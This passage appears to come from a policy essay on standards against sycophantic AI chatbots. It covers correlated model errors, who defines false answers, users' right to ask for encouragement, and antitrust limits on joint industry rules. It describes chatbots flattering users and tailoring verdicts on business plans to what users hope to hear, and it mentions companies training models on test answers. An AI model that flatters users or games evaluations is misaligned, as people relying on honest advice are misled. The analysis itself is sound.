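### The risk of a shared mistake

A common standard could make the models' errors more alike. If every company trained its model on the same example business plans, and the people who wrote them underestimated how much café customers spend at weekends, all the chatbots might reject the same viable café plans. A founder who asked a second chatbot would then get the same wrong answer.

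The earlier formula for models that share an answer with probability *r* gives a rough idea of when this would matter. If each model approves an unsound plan with probability *p*, all ten approve it with a probability of about *rp*, since ten independent approvals are very unlikely. With *r* at 0.4, roughly the figure from Kohli's nine judges, and *p* at 30%, all ten approve 12% of unsound plans. If a standard lowered *p* to 5% but raised *r* to 0.6, all ten would approve only 3%. Even if the models became identical, they would all approve only 5%.

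The objection is stronger when a standard barely improves accuracy. If *p* falls from 10% to 8% while *r* doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of unsound plans that every model approves rises from 4% to 6.4%. A shopper would find it harder to get an unsound plan approved, but an honest checker would be more likely to get the same bad advice from every model.

A common rule that a model's verdict shouldn't depend on what the user hopes for would leave each company free to use its own data and methods, whereas a common answer key would push all the models towards the same verdicts. Keeping the test questions secret and changing them would help prevent both this convergence and cheating, because companies couldn't train their models on one set of answers.

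### Who decides what is true, and for whom

Any rule against false answers needs somebody to decide which answers are false. The attorneys general define a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, which taken literally would include every mistake a chatbot makes. Few people would want an official to rule on whether a café in a particular street will succeed, and on political questions such a power would be dangerous. OpenAI recognises part of the difficulty in its own rules, where it tells models to follow the strongest evidence on factual questions but generally to take no side on moral ones.

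Testers can assess much of what matters for candour without an official truth. They can check whether a model gives opposite verdicts to two users who differ only in what they hope to hear, and they can compare old forecasts with what happened. They still have to use judgment, because some reversals are reasonable. If one person loves early mornings and another hates them, a model can sensibly recommend a bakery to only the first.

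A further objection is that adults are entitled to seek the answers they like. People choose sympathetic friends and encouraging books, and no one requires horoscopes to be calibrated. OpenAI, in a passage of the October 2026 Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that decides for itself what the user really wants. The model should point out what the user has overlooked and leave the decision to them.

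A minimum standard of candour respects users' freedom to enjoy a flattering answer if it lets them ask openly for encouragement. It protects people who want an honest opinion and believe they are getting one, because they can't protect themselves if flattery is the default and users aren't told. The freedom to enjoy flattery doesn't include a right to present it as impartial. If the founder's spouse has savings in the shop, the spouse has an interest in knowing that the founder asked for encouragement. A label in the reply would help, although the founder could crop it out before printing.

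### Antitrust

Competition law complicates any agreement between AI companies on how their chatbots behave, because the companies compete on that behaviour. If they all promised to stop flattering users, customers who prefer flattery would have fewer products to choose from. The companies might argue that competition leads to bad advice, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a group of competitors can't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

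Agreeing on candour is different from agreeing on prices, and courts often accept technical standards that help customers. A company could also adopt Anthropic's published rules on its own. But a joint promise with penalties for companies that break it would probably carry more legal risk than most companies would want without official guidance.

Shared tests may raise fewer problems because each company stays free to decide how its model behaves. One could publish a high score for candour while another advertised the warmest chatbot, and customers would know more about both. The companies could still breach competition law if they used the tests to shut out a rival, or exchanged plans for unreleased models while designing them. They could avoid most of that risk by letting an independent institute write the questions and test models already on sale, because they would not need to talk to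 one another. Legislation would also avoid an agreement between competitors, but it takes longer to write and much longer to correct.
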